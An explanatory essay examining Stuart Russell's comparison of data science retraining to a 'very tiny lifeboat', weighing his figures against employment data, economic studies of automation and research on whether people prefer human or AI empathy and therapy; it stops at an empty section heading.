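# Stuart Russell's comparison of data science to a "very tiny lifeboat"

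## What Russell wrote and where the comparison came from

Stuart Russell wrote "Data science is a very tiny lifeboat for a giant cruise ship" in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the best-known university textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. Most of *Human Compatible* is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The comparison comes from a short discussion of what happens to workers when machines can do their jobs. Russell dismisses one popular remedy, turning those workers into data scientists, who use statistics and programming to draw conclusions from large amounts of data.

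That remedy is a form of retraining, which means teaching workers who have lost their jobs, or may lose them, the skills of another occupation. It is meant to address technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines do it more cheaply. The economist John Maynard Keynes brought the problem to wide attention in 1930, during the Great Depression, with his essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". As Russell relates, Keynes saw the unemployment of his day as a "temporary phase of maladjustment", in which industry learned to save labour faster than the economy could find new uses for it. Yet Keynes did not expect full employment to return in the long run. He thought that after another century of technical progress, people would need to work far less, and their lasting problem would be how to use their leisure. Russell finds the idea that machines could replace workers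 as far back as Aristotle, who wrote in the *Politics* that master workmen would not need servants if shuttles could weave by themselves.

Russell thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people can. He argues that societies have long used most people as robots, so nobody should be surprised if real robots take over the work. Office jobs are also at risk. His examples include insurance underwriting, customer service and some technical work, such as the routine programming that companies now outsource.

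### The passage on page 120

The sentence is on page 120 of the US edition (Viking), in a section called "Eliminating Work as We Know It" (pages 113 to 124). The section follows a discussion of autonomous weapons in chapter 4, "Misuses of AI". None of the book's ten chapters is about economics. Russell writes that he is "by no means qualified" to give an opinion on what is essentially a matter for economists, but he suspects that the issue is too important to leave entirely to them.

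Viking's page proofs of 7 August 2019 have "cruise ship". Penguin published the British paperback of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020 and reissued it with an afterword in 2023. Its chapters have the same page numbers as Viking's, and the lines of its opening chapter break at the same words. Penguin evidently reused the American typesetting, so British readers very probably also have "cruise ship" on page 120, not "cruise liner".

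Russell leads up to the comparison by describing an old dispute about automation and jobs. He writes that everyone agrees employment falls at once when an employer finds a machine to do a person's work. The disagreement is about compensation effects, which create work elsewhere through lower prices, higher demand and the building of the machines, for example. Optimists believe these effects eventually make up the loss, and point to the new jobs that followed earlier industrial revolutions. Pessimists reply that machines will do the new jobs too. Workers who lost physical work could once sell mental work, but they have nothing left to sell when machines can do both. Russell illustrates the pessimists' fear with a scene from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which two horses discuss the internal combustion engine in 1900. One expects new jobs for horses because new jobs had always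 turned up before, but Russell adds that most horses became pet food.

On page 120 Russell returns to the horses, whose fate he attributes to mechanical transport becoming cheaper than their upkeep. Likewise, if a machine can do a job for less than a person needs to live on, employers have no reason to pay anyone a living wage for it. People who cannot compete for the remaining highly skilled jobs then face wages below the poverty line. Russell quotes the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who thought some categories of labour might become unable to earn a subsistence income. Russell expects people in this position to be "rather unhappy" with their governments.

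Russell writes that governments have begun to pay some attention to the problem. Most have already discovered, he says, that retraining everyone "as a data scientist or robot engineer" is a "nonstarter", because the world might need five or ten million of these specialists while a billion or so jobs are at risk. The lifeboat comparison is in the next sentence.

In context, Russell's claim is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. The lifeboat is employment in data science, as he explains in an endnote, and the passengers are the people whose jobs are at risk. He objects that data science has too few jobs for them. He does not argue that adults cannot learn statistics, or that data science is a poor career for those who get into it. Nor does he reject retraining for other occupations, since four pages later he calls for new training programmes for a very different kind of work. The comparison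 leaves out robot engineers, whom he counts in the sentence before it.

The comparison also depends on Russell's forecast about routine labour. If machines take over much less of that work than he expects, or do so slowly enough for most of the workers to retire first, far fewer people need a lifeboat and a small one is less of a problem. Russell acknowledges this uncertainty when he makes the forecast, a page earlier, so a reader who sees only the lifeboat sentence will miss it.

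The remark about governments is the least supported part of the passage. Russell names no government that considered mass retraining in data science and gave it up, and the one endnote at this point refers to a conversation with an official who thought her own country was an exception. He cites Summers for the danger to wages, but no study for the number of data scientists the world will need.

Directly after the lifeboat comparison, Russell turns to people working on "transition plans" and asks what the transition is supposed to lead to. He argues that planning one requires a plausible picture of a desirable economy in which machines do most of what people now call work. He spends the rest of the section looking for that picture. He considers Keynes's future of leisure, which its modern supporters would usually pay for with a universal basic income (a regular payment to every adult, whether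 or not they work), and then a future in which most people provide personal services to one another.

### Endnote 27 and Singapore

Russell writes in endnote 27 (p. 310) that the analogy "comes from a discussion with Yong Ying-I", whom he describes as head of Singapore's Public Service Division, which manages the country's civil service. He says she "conceded that it was correct on the global scale", but noted that "Singapore is small enough to fit in the lifeboat."

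Russell does not say whether he or Yong first used the image. The word "conceded" suggests that Russell made the comparison and Yong responded, but "comes from a discussion with" is an odd way to describe an idea Russell had alone. It is safest to attribute the wording to Russell's book and the idea to the conversation.

The note gives no date for the conversation, but Yong's career gives a rough limit. She ran the Public Service Division as its permanent secretary, or senior civil servant, from 2012, and the division's *Changes in Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2019) announced her move to the Ministry of Communications and Information from 1 April 2019. If Russell gave the title she held when they talked, the conversation took place before that date. She had been in her new post for four months when Viking prepared the proofs.

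Yong, who accepted the comparison for the world as a whole, had spent part of her career building the kind of programme whose limits it describes. She is an economist by training, according to the Civil Service College's biography *Yong Ying-I*. As permanent secretary of the Ministry of Manpower from 2002, she set up and chaired the Workforce Development Agency to make local workers more employable. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022) also lists "workforce transformation" among the initiatives she oversaw between 2012 and 2019.

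Singapore's policy at the time covered much more than data science. Its centrepiece was SkillsFuture, a national scheme of subsidised adult training. In January 2016 the government gave every citizen aged 25 or over a credit of 500 Singapore dollars towards approved courses. The labour news site LabourBeat reported that about 431,000 people had used it nearly three years later. SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency behind the scheme, counted about 465,000 participants across all its programmes in 2018 and about 500,000 in 2019 (*500,000 Individuals and 14,000 Enterprises Benefitted from SkillsFuture Programmes in 2019*, 2020). People spent their credit mostly on courses in information technology, food and beverage, and productivity and innovation. Participation has since risen, to 606,000 people in 2025, according to the agency's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture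 Credit* (2026).

Even the digital part of the policy had modest aims for most people. One programme, SkillsFuture for Digital Workplace, was open to all Singaporeans without a means test and had trained 25,000 of them by January 2019. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2019) explained that the aim was for people to be comfortable in a highly automated workplace, not to become computer experts. For data science itself, the government set a target for its own staff. Smart Nation's *Digital Government Blueprint (Summary)* (2018), published while Yong still led the Public Service Division, called for 20,000 public officers to be trained in data analytics and data science by 2023. Smart Nation's *Digital Government* page shows that the government reached that number, but civil servants who take a course in data analytics usually gain a new skill without changing occupation.

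Much of SkillsFuture is also not the kind of retraining that matters for Russell's argument. In the agency's 2019 survey of more than 43,000 trainees, 86 percent said they could do their work better after the course. That is a good result for people who still have that work, but it is little evidence of whether someone whose occupation has disappeared can move into another one. Singapore also had not tried to retrain its whole workforce in data science.

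Yong's reply is correct as arithmetic. People Matters' *Singapore saw a total of 11,020 layoffs in 2018* gives 3,462,000 people in employment in December 2018, excluding foreign domestic workers, which is fewer than the lower of Russell's two estimates of the places available. But to employ all of them in data science and robot engineering, Singapore would have to hold between a third and 70 percent of the world's jobs in those fields and sell most of that work abroad. She may well have meant only that the smaller number of Singaporeans who lose their jobs could find places. Either way, a small country can do this only because larger ones do not take the same jobs, and her exception does not undermine Russell's comparison for other countries.

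### An earlier version without the lifeboat

Russell had already made the argument in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a collection of conversations with 23 people in AI research and business. He told Ford that governments had decided to train people as data scientists or robot engineers because those were the jobs of the future. He thought this was clearly wrong as a general solution, since the world did not need a billion such people, "just a few million". It might suit a small place like Singapore or Dubai, but no major country would find enough jobs of that kind. He added that such jobs did exist and that training more people for them made sense, but he denied that this solved the long-term problem. That qualification, which is missing from Russell's own book, supports the narrow reading of the lifeboat sentence.

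In the same interview, Russell was more cautious about timing than his lifeboat image might suggest. He said many people who talked about automation overestimated what current AI could do and underestimated how hard it was to fit it into large organisations. He also found it hard to predict which occupations would go first, or when.

Ford held his interviews between February and August 2018. TradeArabia's *AI's opportunities, limitations in focus at summit* (2018) reported that Russell spoke at the World Government Summit in Dubai that February, so the interview probably dates from about then. In it, Russell already names Singapore as the exception. He may have had his discussion with Yong by then, or he may have thought of her objection before she raised it. The interview's date can't settle which, because Ford let the people he interviewed revise and expand the edited text before publication.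 Goldman Sachs's summary of a talk by Russell on AI and the future of work doesn't help either, because it is undated and the remarks it quotes are about technical progress and conflicts between people's interests.

Russell changed his account of what governments believed between the interview and the book. In the 2018 interview, he described training people as data scientists as their "current mindset". In the August 2019 proofs of the book, he wrote that most of them had "already discovered" that it would not work. The two accounts are at most eighteen months apart, which is a short time for so many governments to change their minds, and Russell offers no evidence for either.

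## Whether technical retraining could replace the lost jobs

Russell's case against training everyone as a data scientist does not depend on what governments believed in 2019. It rests on three claims:

1. About a billion jobs are at risk from machines.
2. The world might need five or ten million data scientists and robot engineers.
3. Other new work will not fill the gap.

The two figures are enough to rule out this kind of retraining as the general answer. Five to ten million places would cover only 0.5 to 1 percent of a billion displaced workers, and less in practice, because people who already do these jobs hold many of the places. The claim about other work is more important, because if the economy produces enough other jobs, a shortage of places in data science hardly matters.

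### Checking the two figures

Russell gives no source in the passage for either number. UN News (2026) reported a global unemployment rate of about 4.9 percent, or 186 million people, which implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom some 3.6 billion have work. A billion jobs would be a little over a quarter of the total, which is consistent with Russell's expectation that machines will take over essentially all routine labour. But UN News also reported that nearly 300 million workers earn less than three dollars a day, and a machine would have to be extremely cheap to undercut them. Some routine work may therefore stay with people for longer than Russell expects.

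US figures allow a rough estimate of how many people data science could employ worldwide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics page *Data Scientists* lists 245,900 jobs in 2024. The bureau has since published projections for 2025 to 2035, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026) gives the increase for data scientists as 34.6 percent, or 95,400 jobs. That implies about 276,000 data scientists in 2025, or 0.16 percent of all US jobs. If every country employed data scientists at that rate, there would be about 5.8 million worldwide, or about 7.6 million at the share projected for 2035.

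Both results fall within Russell's range, though he includes robot engineers and this estimate does not. Most countries probably employ fewer data scientists per worker than the United States does, so his range looks reasonable and perhaps generous. His argument also doesn't depend on precise figures, because even if he overstated the number of jobs at risk tenfold, there would be places for at most a tenth of the workers.

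### Housepainters and the demand for their work

Russell uses housepainting to show how automation can first create jobs and then destroy them. In his example, the width of the brush stands for the degree of automation. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years, and essentially nobody works as a housepainter. At a millimetre, a few painters do murals in the royal palace, and at a centimetre the nobility become customers. At ten centimetres, most homeowners can afford to have their houses painted, and thousands of painters find work. Rollers and spray guns, which are like a brush a metre wide, make painting even cheaper, but there is a limited number of walls to paint, so the number of painters starts to drop. Finally, one person manages a hundred painting robots, which finish a house in an hour, and very few painters are left.

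As the brush gets wider, the number of painters first rises and then falls. Russell thinks some work is still in the rising phase, such as removing graffiti, inspecting shipping containers and building houses in poorer countries. He puts lift operators in the falling phase and expects most industries to reach it eventually.

In an endnote, Russell credits the mathematics to the economist James Bessen. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen wanted to explain why American textile, steel and car manufacturers added workers for decades while productivity rose quickly, and only later cut jobs. His simplest model covers one industry. Competition keeps the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, so the price falls as productivity rises. The number of workers equals the quantity customers buy divided by output per worker.

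The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If productivity rises by one percent, employment changes by the elasticity minus one, in percent. For larger changes the effect compounds. Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves:

- With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much. Each worker produces twice as much, so the industry needs 1.41 times as many workers, and employment rises by 41 percent.
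- With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only 1.41 times as much. The industry needs 0.71 times as many workers, and employment falls by 29 percent.

Bessen attributes the upside-down U to demand becoming less elastic as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for clothes they badly need, so a lower price leads them to buy it for many other uses, such as curtains. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, people buy little more of it when the price falls further. His estimates, which he calls very rough, show large falls in elasticity in all three industries.

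| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, rising output per worker reduced employment instead. Makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although Bessen attributes part of that loss to foreign trade.

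Bessen's model supports Russell's curve, but it does not show that most industries will reach its far end, as Russell forecasts. Bessen limits his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets may saturate after that. He also assumes that machines take over only some of the tasks in a job. If machines take over every task, cheaper products no longer help the workers, because nobody needs workers to make the products.

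Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, the lift operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Russell uses the same job as his example. Bessen expected partial automation to remain the rule for another decade or two because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks, but that reason is weaker in 2026.

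### Compensation effects

A curve for one industry cannot show what happens to total employment, because people who stop painting houses may find work elsewhere. Russell considers three compensation effects.

Some people will build the painting robots, but Russell argues that they must be far fewer than the painters they replace. Otherwise, painting with robots would cost more than painting by hand, and nobody would buy the robots. This is a good argument about the labour needed for each house, but it does not settle how much labour would be needed in total, because cheaper painting could lead to many more houses being painted. The cost of labour also depends on wages, not only on the number of workers.

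Russell expects households to have their walls painted only "a bit more often" when the price drops, which assumes that demand is not very sensitive to price. That is plausible for housepainting in a rich country, but less so for products that many people want and cannot yet afford.

The remaining effect, potentially the largest, is that households that spend less on painting have more to spend on other things, and other industries hire people to meet that demand. Russell gives no separate reply to this. He writes that economists' attempts to measure the effects have been "generally inconclusive", and adds that, in economic theory, people can gain from automation on average without every person gaining.

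He also disputes two examples that optimists like to cite, bank tellers and retail cashiers. The number of American bank tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010 despite cash machines, but the population grew by half in that time and the financial sector by more than 400 percent. About 100,000 tellers then lost their jobs between 2010 and 2016. The number of retail cashiers per head fell by 5 percent between 1997 and 2015. These figures show that cash machines and barcodes did not protect those jobs, but they do not track where the workers went.

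### The study that Russell cites through a newspaper

To support his view that automation eventually reduces jobs in most industries, Russell quotes a February 2019 *New York Times* article in which Eduardo Porter wrote that over 40 years jobs had fallen "in every single industry that introduced technologies to enhance productivity". Russell describes the research behind this claim, by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons, as a careful econometric study. He does not mention that it found the opposite effect on total employment.

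Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. For each industry, they used average productivity growth in the same industry in other countries, so that local hiring decisions would not distort the measure. They estimated how progress in an industry affected employment in that industry, among its customers and suppliers, and across the economy through higher incomes.

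Over the 37 years, productivity growth reduced employment by about 8.2 percent in the industries where it occurred. The newspaper sentence resembles this finding, although the estimate is an average across industries and not a count of jobs in each one. Job gains elsewhere were larger. Industries that bought cheaper or better supplies hired more people, and so did industries that benefited from higher incomes across the economy. Overall, Autor and Salomons estimated that productivity growth raised total employment by about 18 log points, or just under 20 percent.

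The study gives little support to the claim that other work will not fill the gap, because on its estimates other work more than filled it for almost four decades. According to the Brookings summary of Autor and Salomons's *Is automation labor-displacing?* (2018), automation "has not been employment-displacing".

But the same work supports Russell's worry about pay. Autor and Salomons estimated that productivity growth cut labour's share of income by about 10 percent over the period, with no offsetting gains in other industries. That effect was absent in the 1970s and grew later. Russell makes a similar point with figures from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Wages and productivity in the United States rose together from 1947 to 1973, but then wages stagnated while productivity roughly doubled.

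Neither result settles what AI will do. Autor and Salomons's main data end in 2007, and their measure, total factor productivity, combines every source of progress, so they could not tell whether AI displaces more labour than earlier technology did. The economist Bryan Seegmiller and his co-authors still describe systematic evidence on technology and the long-run demand for labour as limited. Russell may be right that machines able to do both physical and mental work will break the historical pattern, but he cannot base that forecast on a study of earlier technology.

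### What retraining can do

One can accept Russell's arithmetic and still want to train many more technical specialists. On 6 August 2019, two American computing organisations released *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. In it, Gil and Selman (2019) warned that the need for AI expertise far exceeded the supply. Among other measures, they recommended training AI engineers and technicians through community colleges, workforce retraining programmes, certificates and online degrees.

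The plan does not conflict with Russell's argument, because it aimed to fill vacancies, not to find work for everyone replaced by machines. Its scale reflects that aim. Each proposed national research centre would support about 200 AI engineers and 500 students, and each proposed laboratory would support between 100 and 200 AI engineers and technicians.

Evidence that retraining helps the people who take part would not show that it can replace the lost jobs. Comparing trainees with similar people who did not train can show whether a course raises pay or the chance of finding work. It usually cannot show that the course added a job to the economy, because a trainee who finds work may have taken a job that another applicant would have filled. If the number of data science jobs is fixed, better courses only change who gets them.

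A stronger case for retraining is that it can prepare people for many occupations. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the US to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, only 1.6 percent of them in data science. FOX 10 Phoenix lists 137,800 additional jobs for nurse practitioners and 155,100 for medical and health services managers. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) gives 847,300 for home health and personal care aides, almost nine times the figure for data scientists. Workers who retire or change jobs will create further vacancies.

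How much retraining would help depends on whether Russell's forecast is right. The ten fastest-growing occupations are projected to add about 500,000 jobs in total, less than 0.3 percent of current US employment. If machines replaced a quarter of American jobs, roughly the share that a billion jobs would be worldwide, more than 40 million people would need other work. Retraining for many occupations is a reasonable response to gradual change, but these projections fall far short of the number of jobs that Russell's scenario would require.

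### Jobs and enrolment in 2025 and 2026

Data science has been growing, but it is still small beside the occupations that are shrinking. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects data scientist to be the third-fastest-growing occupation from 2025 to 2035, and the typical job paid $112,590 a year in 2024. The Daily Herald reported that American employers cut 130,180 customer service jobs, or 4.8 percent of the total, in the year to May 2025. That is more than the 95,400 data science jobs that the bureau expects the country to add in ten years. AI may not have caused all of the cuts, and many of those workers may have found other jobs, but few of them could have become data scientists.

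In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects further job losses in routine office work, including among procurement clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives. TechInformed reported projections that employment will fall by 34 percent for typists and 26 percent for data entry keyers by 2035. Russell had these kinds of jobs in mind, but the bureau expects total US employment to grow by 3.5 percent over the decade.

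In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by how many of their tasks a language model could perform or speed up. They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

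Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mainly assists workers, employment was flat or rising.

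Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and other critics pointed to the pandemic, remote work and excessive hiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations. They also acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They present the results as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect.

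Enrolment in US computer science programmes has begun to fall after years of growth, apparently because students expect fewer jobs in the field. Enrolment doesn't measure how many jobs exist, and the students may be too pessimistic. But a government that wanted to move large numbers of people into this work would now have to persuade them first.

### A small lifeboat, or one where AI does the work

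Russell objected in 2019 that data science has too few jobs, though people who get into a small field could still be secure there. A separate objection by 2026 is that AI does much of the work people would retrain to do, so even a field with plenty of jobs today could lose them before trainees finish.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, describes how this could happen in a related field. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what his staff of about 35 did. As a junior member of the council in the 1990s, he tracked data, ran short analyses and wrote memos, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of that work. He does not think AI could have replaced him as chair, because he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying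 to Congress.

Data scientists also analyse data and write up the results on a computer, so Furman's account is a warning for anyone retraining as one. A career changer also starts as a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may more easily replace knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge that comes from experience. Courses mostly provide the teachable kind. Their finding that older workers have kept their jobs may therefore offer little comfort to a 45-year-old who retrains, since the study groups people by age and not by time in the occupation.

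Even so, AI that does much of a data scientist's work need not reduce the number of data scientists. Bessen's model applies to them as well as to weavers. Employers may hire more people to direct and check the work if AI makes analysis much cheaper and companies respond by wanting far more of it, but they will hire fewer if they already have most of the analysis they can use. The official projection of 34.6 percent growth fits the more hopeful case, but the hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has so far fallen. Yong Ying-I offered Singapore's small size as an answer to the shortage of places, but it would not help if employers everywhere stopped needing beginners.

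## Interpersonal services as the alternative

After dismissing data science as a general answer, Russell first considers Keynes's future of leisure, supported by a universal basic income (UBI). Governments would pay for the UBI with value-added taxes or taxes on income from capital. Anyone who wanted a higher standard of living could still work without losing the payment. Russell notes that UBI has support across the political spectrum, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute to the Green Party.

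Russell thinks that whether people would flourish on a UBI depends on human psychology. Keynes distinguished "purposive" people, who always work towards some later reward, from "delightful" people, who enjoy things directly. He thought countless generations had bred the habit of striving into people, and expected it to disappear gradually. Russell objects that a UBI assumes most people are of the delightful kind. He suggests striving may be part of being human, because lasting fulfilment comes from pursuing a purpose, usually against obstacles, as in climbing Everest rather than taking a helicopter to the summit.

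The example shows that people need something difficult to do, but not that they need a paid job. Most people who climb Everest pay to do it, and a UBI would give others more time for that kind of effort. Russell partly concedes this when he writes that future generations may wonder why anyone worried about work, and he offers his alternative "just in case that change in attitudes is slow in coming".

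Russell's alternative is that most people will supply interpersonal services, which only humans can provide or which people prefer humans to provide. His examples are psychotherapists, executive coaches, tutors, counsellors, companions, and those who look after children and the elderly. He dislikes the phrase "caring professions" because it makes the recipients sound dependent and helpless. He has in mind the help everyone needs with what Keynes called "the art of life itself". This could include teaching people to appreciate or create music, food, gardens or video games.

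In an endnote, Russell points to a similar forecast by the economist Richard Baldwin in *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019). Baldwin also considers competition from foreign workers who do office jobs remotely for less money, so he expects the surviving work to be local as well as human. Tutoring, coaching and therapy over a video link would be exposed to that competition.

### Childcare, surgery and a science of wellbeing

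Many of these jobs pay badly, and Russell thinks this is partly because high incomes and high status usually go to people who add a lot of value to others' lives. Some childcare workers are naturally good at the job, but many are not, because nobody really knows how to do it. Parents hire bored teenagers for a few dollars an hour and food from the fridge. Nobody would hire an orthopaedic surgeon that way, because surgeons spend years learning from centuries of research into the body and can reliably mend broken bones.

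Knowledge of the mind is much weaker. Russell points out that experts still argue about how to teach children to read. He proposes developing a science of how people think and feel, and building training programmes and credentialed professions on it. He imagines "life architects", who would help people plan the overall shape of their lives, and specialists in curiosity or personal resilience. He admits that it sounds odd to call happiness an engineering discipline.

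Russell's proposal is therefore also a retraining programme, and a far larger one than the data science courses he dismisses. Unlike with those courses, much of what it would teach is still unknown. Russell expects the research and the new professions to take decades. On his own forecast, machines could take over routine labour just as soon, so workers could lose their old jobs before anyone can train them for the new ones. He regrets that the work did not start long ago, and qualifies his description of the result with "if it works".

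### Whether people will prefer a human

In McKinsey's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society* (2020), James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, questioned Russell about the demand for human company. Russell said that people would still have their humanity to offer, or what some call empathy. Manyika replied that machines could mimic it, and that some would argue automated systems could show empathy much better than people.

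Russell's first answer was that machines don't know what an experience is like, whereas a person who writes a joke can tell whether it is funny by reading it. His second was about what people want. Machines can simulate empathy, he said, but part of what he values is "that you actually care, not that you appear to care".

Later experiments count against the answer about ability, at least for short written messages. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare replies to descriptions of emotional experiences. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from expert crisis responders or when participants knew which replies were written by AI.

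The answer about caring has held up better. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants found a reply more supportive if they believed a human had written it, although a language model had produced the same words. The label mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from AI at once.

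Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this preference by letting people choose for themselves in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined events such as a father's sudden death, then picked a deck of cards marked "human" or "AI" and read a reply from that source. In three studies they picked the human deck between 57 and 62 percent of the time, but rated the AI replies higher. When students had written the human replies, the AI replies scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point empathy scale. The gap was only about 0.2 in a study that used trained crisis responders and other writers chosen for their quality. The smaller gap mildly supports Russell's belief in training, although the selection of good writers may explain it just as well.

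A 60 percent share is a modest advantage, and the participants paid nothing for either kind of reply. Real customers would usually have to pay much more for the human one.

People sometimes prefer to talk to an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. Between 63 and 76 percent chose the AI, mostly because they expected it to judge them less. The researchers then randomly assigned 944 of them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. AI got clearly better ratings than humans only among people who had chosen AI. But 70 percent of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to a person.

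Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal matters.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
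| Open-ended | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

At the end of the month, most people still said they wanted a human, and their answers don't show whom they later turned to. Even so, ten percentage points is a large shift for one month. Russell's forecast covers decades, so he cannot assume that people's current preference for human company will last.

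The risk probably differs between services. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI and found them less willing to hand over mental health support to AI than travel or communication tasks. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that the case for paying extra for a human is strongest in professional care, therapy and education, and weaker in companionship, where users may accept a substitute.

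Therapy is a harder test than a kind message, because patients want to get better. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports on a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for 263 adults in Sweden. Some patients received written feedback from a therapist and others from a language model, and the researchers misled half of each group about the source. Before the trial, 74 percent of applicants rated human feedback as more credible.

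At the end, patients with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse on a 68-point anxiety scale than those with therapist feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. What patients had been told about the source made no detectable difference either. The trial stopped early, with little more than half the planned number of patients, so it could not rule out a meaningful advantage for human therapists. Patients who received either kind of feedback did no better than those who worked through the course alone, though few of those working alone completed the final questionnaire. The result is therefore little evidence of what a therapist adds in a long conversation. It is more relevant to the number of jobs, because a psychologist checked every AI message and changed none, and therapists normally spend about 20 minutes per patient each week on this feedback.

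Chatbots that deliver the therapy themselves have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled ten studies and found a modest reduction in depression compared with control groups, but eight studies of anxiety showed no significant benefit.

Russell relies partly on customers' preferences, but he also writes that people "should think twice" before letting machines take over interpersonal roles, because being human will be people's main selling point. He told Manyika that people might want to reserve these relationships for humans. He proposes no law to do so, but his forecast may well depend on one if machines become cheaper and many customers find them good enough.

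Applied to teaching, such a rule would protect tutors' jobs at the expense of children who will never have a tutor. Russell includes tutors in his list of human occupations, but in the same interview he praised AI tutoring as a way to reach hundreds of millions of people who have no education at all. His case against robots that imitate people is stronger. He calls them a form of dishonesty and worries about small children in the care of machines that look like parents and seem to love them.

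### Whether better knowledge would raise pay

Russell told Manyika that parents pay $6 an hour for childcare and patients pay $6,000 an hour for an orthopaedic surgeon. Both figures are exaggerated. The US federal minimum wage was $7.25 at the time, and a surgeon who earned $6,000 an hour would make about $12 million a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $15 an hour for childcare workers and about $17 for home health and personal care aides. Both wages are still less than a third of a typical data scientist's pay.

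Better knowledge might narrow the pay gap, but other causes would remain. A patient needs a surgeon for only a few hours, and an insurer or the state often pays, whereas a small child needs care all week for years. At $60 an hour, a full-time carer for one child would cost about $120,000 a year, which few parents could afford however good the carer was. Governments fund much of the care of elderly and disabled people, and the rates they set limit what employers can pay. Carers also have little bargaining power, because many work alone in private homes and a strike would hurt the people they look after. Many people can do the work without long training, and some accept low pay because they find it rewarding.

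Even if customers came to value human care more highly, the workers might not benefit, because the extra money could go to someone else. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* points out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of this work.

A deeper problem with the comparison to surgery is that surgeons earn a lot partly because there are few of them. Long training and licensing keep most people out, so those who qualify can charge more. Russell's new credentials could do the same for a small profession of life architects, but he wants interpersonal services to employ most of the population. If hundreds of millions of people held these credentials, competition would push down their prices, even if their training worked as well as a surgeon's.

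### Who would pay for the services

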